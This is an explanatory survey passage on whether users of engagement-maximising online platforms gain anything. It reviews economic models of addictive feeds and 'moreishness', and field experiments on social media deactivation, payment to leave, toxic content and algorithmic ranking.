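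The sources here are uniform in style, which differs from the duplication that helped Knoepfle's user. Each source still makes its own errors, so a reader learns something from every one.

The market can also waste readers' time. If the kind of source that survives is not the clearest, a shift towards clearer sources can save readers attention while still letting the sources break even. Galperti and Trevino attribute this waste partly to the market's use of attention as its "currency". A price can adjust freely to reflect the cost of producing information, but giving attention is itself a burden on readers, and sources don't always take that burden into account.

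Even so, readers in this model can keep a surplus, because they decide how long to spend on each source and no source can hold its content back. They do lose variety and some of their time. The model's readers are identical, but Galperti and Trevino expect readers with different tastes to support different kinds of sources.

### A dominant platform and users who don't react

Competition makes a platform treat its users better only if they respond to better offers. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which many do not, though it deals with harmful content rather than information. A dominant platform and an entrant each choose what share of their feed to fill with harmful content, which keeps users on the platform longer but lowers their well-being. If both choose the same share, users are better off on the dominant platform. Rational users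 consider the harm when choosing between the two, and naive users ignore it.

Users would be best off if everyone joined the dominant platform and saw no harmful content. This never happens in equilibrium, because a platform with an advantage can always add a little harmful content without losing anyone. The table is calculated from the parameters of one of the paper's numerical examples, where using no platform is worth 0.

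| Situation | Harmful share, dominant platform | Harmful share, entrant | Rational users get | Naive users get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome for users | 0% | no users | 10 | 10 |
| Competition, more than about 14% rational | 46% | 0%, no users | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Competition, fewer than about 8% rational | 100% | 18% | 0 | −4 |
| Monopoly, more than about 8% rational | 70% | none | 0 | 0 |

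When enough users are rational, the entrant protects all users even though none of them join it. Its harmless feed would be worth 3.25 to them, so the dominant platform has to offer at least as much. When few users are rational, the dominant platform stops trying to attract them and shows the naive users only harmful content. The rational users move to the entrant, which is now the only platform they would accept, so despite the competition it is effectively a monopolist for them and takes their whole surplus.

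Banchio and colleagues prove that, when both kinds of equilibrium are possible, users are always worse off if some of them join the entrant than if all stay with the dominant platform. Competition can even be worse for users than monopoly. If slightly more than 8% of users are rational, a monopolist moderates its feed to keep them. With a rival in the market, it would have to moderate the feed much more to keep them, so it often prefers to exploit the naive users. For the same reason, helping the entrant improve is good for users only up to a point.

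The fall from 10 to 3.25 comes from the dominant platform's advantage over the entrant, not from naivety, because rational users suffer it too. If the platforms are equally good and enough users are rational, there is an equilibrium without any harmful content. The further fall, to 0 for rational users and −4 for naive ones, requires a group that stays with the dominant platform whatever it shows, but those users don't have to be naive. In an extension where everyone is rational but some users can't leave, Banchio and colleagues again find that nobody gains from using a platform once the market has split in this way. Naivety is needed to explain why people who could leave stay on a platform that makes them worse off than using none.

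Ichihashi and Kim (2023), in *Addictive Platforms*, find that competition can do harm even when users are not naive and no platform is dominant. In their model, a platform can make its service more addictive, which lowers the benefit of joining but raises the benefit of each extra minute spent on it. If attention is scarce, rivals do this to take time from one another, and the quality of their services falls.

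### Which kinds of rivalry protect her

Competition can also protect a user when the rivals have different aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) shows that competition can force AI advisers to reveal everything if the user's aims are close to a weighted average of theirs. Engagement-maximising platforms don't meet this condition, because each aims to take more of her time, and no weighted average of those aims includes her wish to spend less of it.

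Opposed aims don't guarantee that users benefit either. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), a single sender leaves the receiver with only the default payoff. Adding an opposing sender raises that payoff in some equilibria but not in others. At one critical value of the second sender's budget, two equilibria give the senders identical payoffs, but only one benefits the receiver.

How much a user gains from competition between engagement-maximising platforms depends less on the number of rivals than on whether one of them could replace the platform she is on. She recovers nearly all the benefit if another site holds the same information, she can see what it will give her, and she can move there freely. If each site has some information the others lack, she recovers part of the benefit, provided that one site's information can substitute for another's. Competition doesn't help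 her if she needs the information from all the sites together, or if she can judge a rival only after going to the trouble of switching.

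## Do users of real platforms gain nothing, and is this the reason?

A direct test of the theory might take a large group of people about to rent a flat, let half of them read the reviews on a site for as long as they like, and have the others choose straight away. The researcher would then compare how well the two groups chose and subtract what the first group's reading time was worth to them. If the site maximises engagement as the models describe, the first group should choose better, but on average the value of the time they spent reading should cancel the whole improvement.

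None of the field experiments below does this. Researchers have mostly measured what a whole service is worth to its users, how people feel after giving it up, or what they say about the posts they see.

Quizzes, mood measures and satisfaction surveys can mislead as tests of the zero-surplus claim. A quiz about what users know measures only the gain from information, which should be positive under the theory. Mood can worsen even when information helps, since a report of damp may save someone from a bad flat and still upset her. Satisfaction surveys after each visit would give too favourable a result, because most visits under a dilution end with a gain.

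The closest practical measure of a user's gain is the payment she would need, before she opens the site, to stay away from it. If she thinks it through, this figure already accounts for the time she would save, so it should be close to zero for a user with no surplus. On a social platform, however, it also includes the value of entertainment and contact with friends, which the models only partly cover. The figure also depends on her alternatives. If she can open Instagram when she gives up Facebook, it measures Facebook's value relative to Instagram, not relative to having no information.

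### A user who finds it hard to stop

The main rival explanation is that people stay online longer than they want to. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a user with two selves. Her reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, while her impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one automatically, even if her reflective self would rather leave.

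Suppose each item takes up time that is worth $w$ to her elsewhere. While she still wants more, an item is worth $v$ to her on average. After each one there is a probability $b$ that she wants to continue, and once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Each item also has a probability $m$ of appealing to her impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its *moreishness*. She therefore looks at $1/(1-b)$ items on average because she wants them, and at another $m/(1-m)$ because she cannot stop:

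$$\text{gain}=\frac{v-w}{1-b}-\frac{m\,w}{1-m},\qquad \text{length of visit}=\frac{1}{1-b}+\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If the gain would be negative, her reflective self does not open the app. The table applies these formulas to five feeds, with $w=1$.

| Feed | Value per item | Chance of wanting more | Moreishness | Items per visit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Somewhat moreish | 3 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
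| Very moreish | 3 | 1/2 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Drawn out | 1.5 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The last three feeds each keep her for six items, but her gain from them ranges from 0 to 12. A platform that measures only how long she stays cannot tell them apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy and takes long visits as a sign that they are. Such a platform would still prefer the very moreish feed to the original one. In their account, users can gain nothing even though the platform never puts its revenue ahead of their interests.

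They also prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the feed that produces the longest visits gives the user a gain of exactly zero. The same happens in another of their examples, in which more moreish items are also worth more to her reflective self. The only limit on the platform is her decision to stay away, which plays the same role as the participation constraint in the rational models. In the example, the platform would see her visits grow steadily longer as moreishness rises to 0.8, but above that level she stops coming.

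Both accounts therefore predict a surplus of zero, and a researcher who found one would still not know why.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. They illustrate the second case with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. This case involves no impulse and is close to what the platform does in the rational models, so the two accounts overlap here too. The drawn-out feed in the table triples the length of the original visit and lowers her gain from 4 to 3.

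They show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless if none of the feeds the platform can offer is very moreish and all of them are worth about the same per item. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and the value per item is always within 0.05 of 3. If the best feed for a user would hold her for five items and give her a gain of about 10, the most engaging feed gives her at most about 0.66 less.

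The condition about equal value matters a great deal here, because a platform that can pad a feed with irrelevant items can choose among feeds whose value per item differs widely. Dilution might take this form in practice. Making content less moreish would therefore not protect a rational user from a platform that dilutes its information.

### Where the two explanations differ

To tell the explanations apart, a researcher needs to observe something that would differ between them. The table compares a rational user under a dilution with a user whose impulsive self keeps her scrolling. In both cases, the platform has already maximised engagement.

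| Observation | Rational user | User with an impulsive self |
|---|---|---|
| Payment she needs beforehand to stay away | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| How she rates long visits | Worse than short ones | Worse than short ones, if the content is moreish enough |
| A tool that ends her visit once she has had enough | Worth nothing to her | Worth paying for |
| A brief prompt that asks whether she wants to go on | No effect | Shorter visits |
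| Getting what she came for at the start | She leaves at once | She may keep scrolling |

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users to find out whether longer visits leave them better or worse off. This could help a platform that already suspects its content is too moreish, but the survey would not distinguish between the two accounts, because the users who wait longest also end up worst off under a dilution, even though none of them lacks self-control.

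Whether users would pay for limits on their own use is a better test. A rational user can already leave whenever she likes, so if the feed stays the same, a limit only removes options. In the example with a moreishness of 0.8, the other user would give up up to 4 for a tool that stopped her at the right moment.

It is less clear whether she would pay to be kept off the app completely. In the basic model, her reflective self decides whether to open it, so she could stay away without paying. She would pay for a block only if the app could reach her impulsive self before her reflective self had decided. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how this can happen when people come across a platform's videos embedded elsewhere, without having chosen to visit the platform.

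A rational user who is indifferent between staying and leaving would leave if the prompt added any delay, and a researcher might mistake this for regained self-control.

### What students would need to be paid

The valuation study most relevant to the zero-surplus claim is an experiment by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*, December 2025). They recruited more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023. The main samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, along with similar or smaller numbers of non-users.

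The students repeatedly chose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in return for between $0 and $200. A computer would later make one of them a real offer, and their earlier choices decided whether they received it, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. Bursztyn and colleagues then repeated the exercise for two other situations, one in which they would also ask the other participating students at the same university to leave in return for payment, and one in which everyone taking part would leave together.

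| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would *pay* for everyone to leave together | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave together | 60% | 46% |

The first row counts against the zero-surplus claim if we apply the claim to the whole service. If a platform left its users no surplus, they would leave for almost nothing, but only 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users asked for no payment. The amounts are modest, though. TikTok users wanted just under $2 a day on average, and the median user of either app wanted about half that.

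Some of this money does not reflect the value of the platform's information. Students who took part had to hand over their usernames and upload screenshots of their phone use, so the payments also cover that nuisance, as well as the value of friends and entertainment on the platform. Even if a platform maximised engagement exactly as in the models, it would have to leave some surplus to users whose preferences it could not observe. The study therefore contradicts the claim that users gain nothing at all from TikTok as a whole, but it does not measure how much surplus the information alone leaves them.

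The third row changes what "no better off" means. In the models, the payoff from leaving does not depend on anyone else. Bursztyn and colleagues allow it to fall as more people use the product, because those who stay away miss out. The payment a user needs to leave alone is then the sum of two things:

$$\underbrace{\$55}_{\text{to leave alone}}=\underbrace{-\$24}_{\text{value compared with nobody using it}}+\underbrace{\$79}_{\text{loss from being the only one off it}} .$$

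For Instagram, the loss from being left out is $53. These figures are calculated from the averages and rest on the rough assumption that a student's university represents her whole social world. The answers from non-users are more direct, and show that they would pay $65 on average for other students to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

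This third explanation for why people use platforms that do them little good requires neither withheld information nor weak self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that even fully rational users can fall into such a *product market trap*, in which people use something they wish did not exist. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at UNSW Business School that similarly attributes continued use to the disadvantages of being off the network, not to addiction.

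It also means that the participation constraint protects users less than the models suggest. If everyone else's use of a platform lowers a student's payoff from leaving by $79, a platform that left her indifferent between staying and leaving would make her $79 worse off than if nobody used it. The average TikTok user in the experiment did better than that, because staying was worth $55 more to her than leaving, but she was still $24 worse off than with no TikTok on campus.

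Bursztyn and colleagues asked the users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. Addiction came up in 33% of the answers about TikTok but only 11% of those about Instagram. Self-control problems therefore seem to partly explain why these users stay on TikTok, and to matter less for Instagram. However, people who scroll on impulse may not describe themselves as addicted, and only about 120 to 130 people per platform answered the question.

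The experiment could not show whether students would pay for help in staying away, which is the observation that would best separate an impulsive user from a rational one. Anyone can deactivate her own account for free, and the researchers could not penalise someone who offered to pay, did not receive help, and then left anyway. They therefore set the minimum payment for leaving on one's own at zero. This matters little for the averages. Even if everyone who asked for nothing would have paid $210 to leave, the average student would still need $38 to leave TikTok and $19 to leave Instagram.

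There are other reasons for caution. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the apps more. The plan for everyone to leave together depended on recruiting two thirds of the students at a university, which never happened. But on average, students in the Instagram part put the chance of reaching that number at about 45%, so they seem to have taken the plan seriously.

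The experiment also included navigation apps, which are much closer to pure information services. Users placed a positive value on these apps whether they left alone or together, and *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of respondents would prefer a world without them. People who want directions evidently keep a good part of their value. The competition models predict this when several rivals can give the same answer and users can switch easily, and the study covered three competing apps, Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze. We would also see this result if these apps did not try to keep people looking at a map.

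### How people feel after leaving

Studies of mood suggest the opposite of what the payments suggest. The largest is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, before the 2020 American election, and recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off it for six weeks. They offered the others $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that both groups experienced leaving.

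At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many outcomes they had tested. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement was equivalent to about 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

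If mood measured the user's whole payoff, a platform that left its users no surplus would have no average effect on mood. The estimated effects are close to zero and suggest that users are slightly better off without the platform. But this gives the theory little support, because people moved most of the time they saved to other apps. Those who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram moved essentially all of the time to other apps. The experiment therefore compared Facebook and Instagram with whatever replaced them. Such a comparison would show no difference if the platform and its replacement both left users no surplus, but also if both were useful to the same degree.

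The study also excluded the users who valued the platform most, and so had the largest surplus to lose, because it only accepted people who would leave for $25 a week. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the experiment.

The two kinds of evidence conflict most clearly in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) randomised 2,897 Facebook users. The median user valued access at $100, as Bursztyn and colleagues note, but deactivation tended to make people feel better, especially those who had felt worst to begin with.

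A rational user who knew how the platform would affect her might still ask for $100, because she could value the information, or contact with her friends, more than a slightly better mood. Someone in a product market trap might ask for it because everyone she knows would still be on Facebook. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's impulsive self wastes time on the platform, but when she calmly names a price she uses her reflective self, which already allows for that time. She would ask for a large payment only if she still expected a large net gain. To explain the $100 by weak self-control alone, we would also have to assume that people underestimate how much time they will waste.

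### What happens when someone changes the feed

Other researchers have changed or compared the content itself. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025), in *Essays on Economics of Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and users spent part of that time on other sites instead.

The rational account can explain a shorter visit. If toxic posts are filler, hiding them brings the user to the useful ones sooner, and she leaves earlier with the same information. But then she would have no reason to look for something else on another site. The move to other sites suggests that at least some users had been getting something from the toxic posts, or had kept reading on impulse because of them.

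To find out which, Beknazar-Yuzbashev added a survey experiment that varied the toxicity of posts. It recorded whether people clicked to reveal the posts, and used a reading task to measure how much better or worse off the posts made them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev concludes from both experiments that toxicity can increase engagement while making users worse off, though the dissertation also describes the welfare results as mixed. This conclusion fits an impulsive user better than a rational one, who would not make an effort to see something she expects to lower her payoff. It does not show that users' surplus is zero, because nobody in the experiment went without the platform's information.

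The same dissertation tests a more specific part of the theory, that people give their attention in exchange for content. Almost 2,000 American Facebook users installed the extension, which recorded what they saw for six weeks and then hid nearly all advertisements for one group. Before that, participants saw on average about one advertisement for every eight posts or comments, but the proportion varied a lot from user to user. In Hébert and Zhong's model, the platform has to tailor what it shows to each user, and this variation is some evidence that real platforms do so, at least with advertising.

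The response to advertising is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of the model. In the running example, a user of the per-click platform would finish in about half the time if an extension removed the advertisements and let her scroll straight to the useful content. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev finds that more advertising lowers engagement, just as a higher price lowers demand, so people who see fewer advertisements appear to use the platform more. They may be visiting more often because each visit leaves them better off. They may also be looking for entertainment that has no natural end, in which case a model of a user with one decision to make would describe them poorly.

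Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what 806 users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

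Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the tweets they would have seen without it, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side. Milli and colleagues infer that users' deliberate choices cannot fully explain what the algorithm shows them.

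This supports the view that time spent is a poor guide to what users want, but it has two weaknesses as a test of the zero-surplus claim. Both feeds contain information, so neither is compared with having none. Participants could also answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent", so a tweet that settled an important decision counted the same as one that was mildly welcome. A dilution consists mostly of irrelevant items, so it would score badly on this scale even if it were valuable.

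Milli and colleagues also built something like the user-optimal benchmark from the ten tweets that each person said she most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. Much of the change came from removing tweets by people on the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had already picked roughly half of them, so a user with control over her whole feed might have chosen quite differently.
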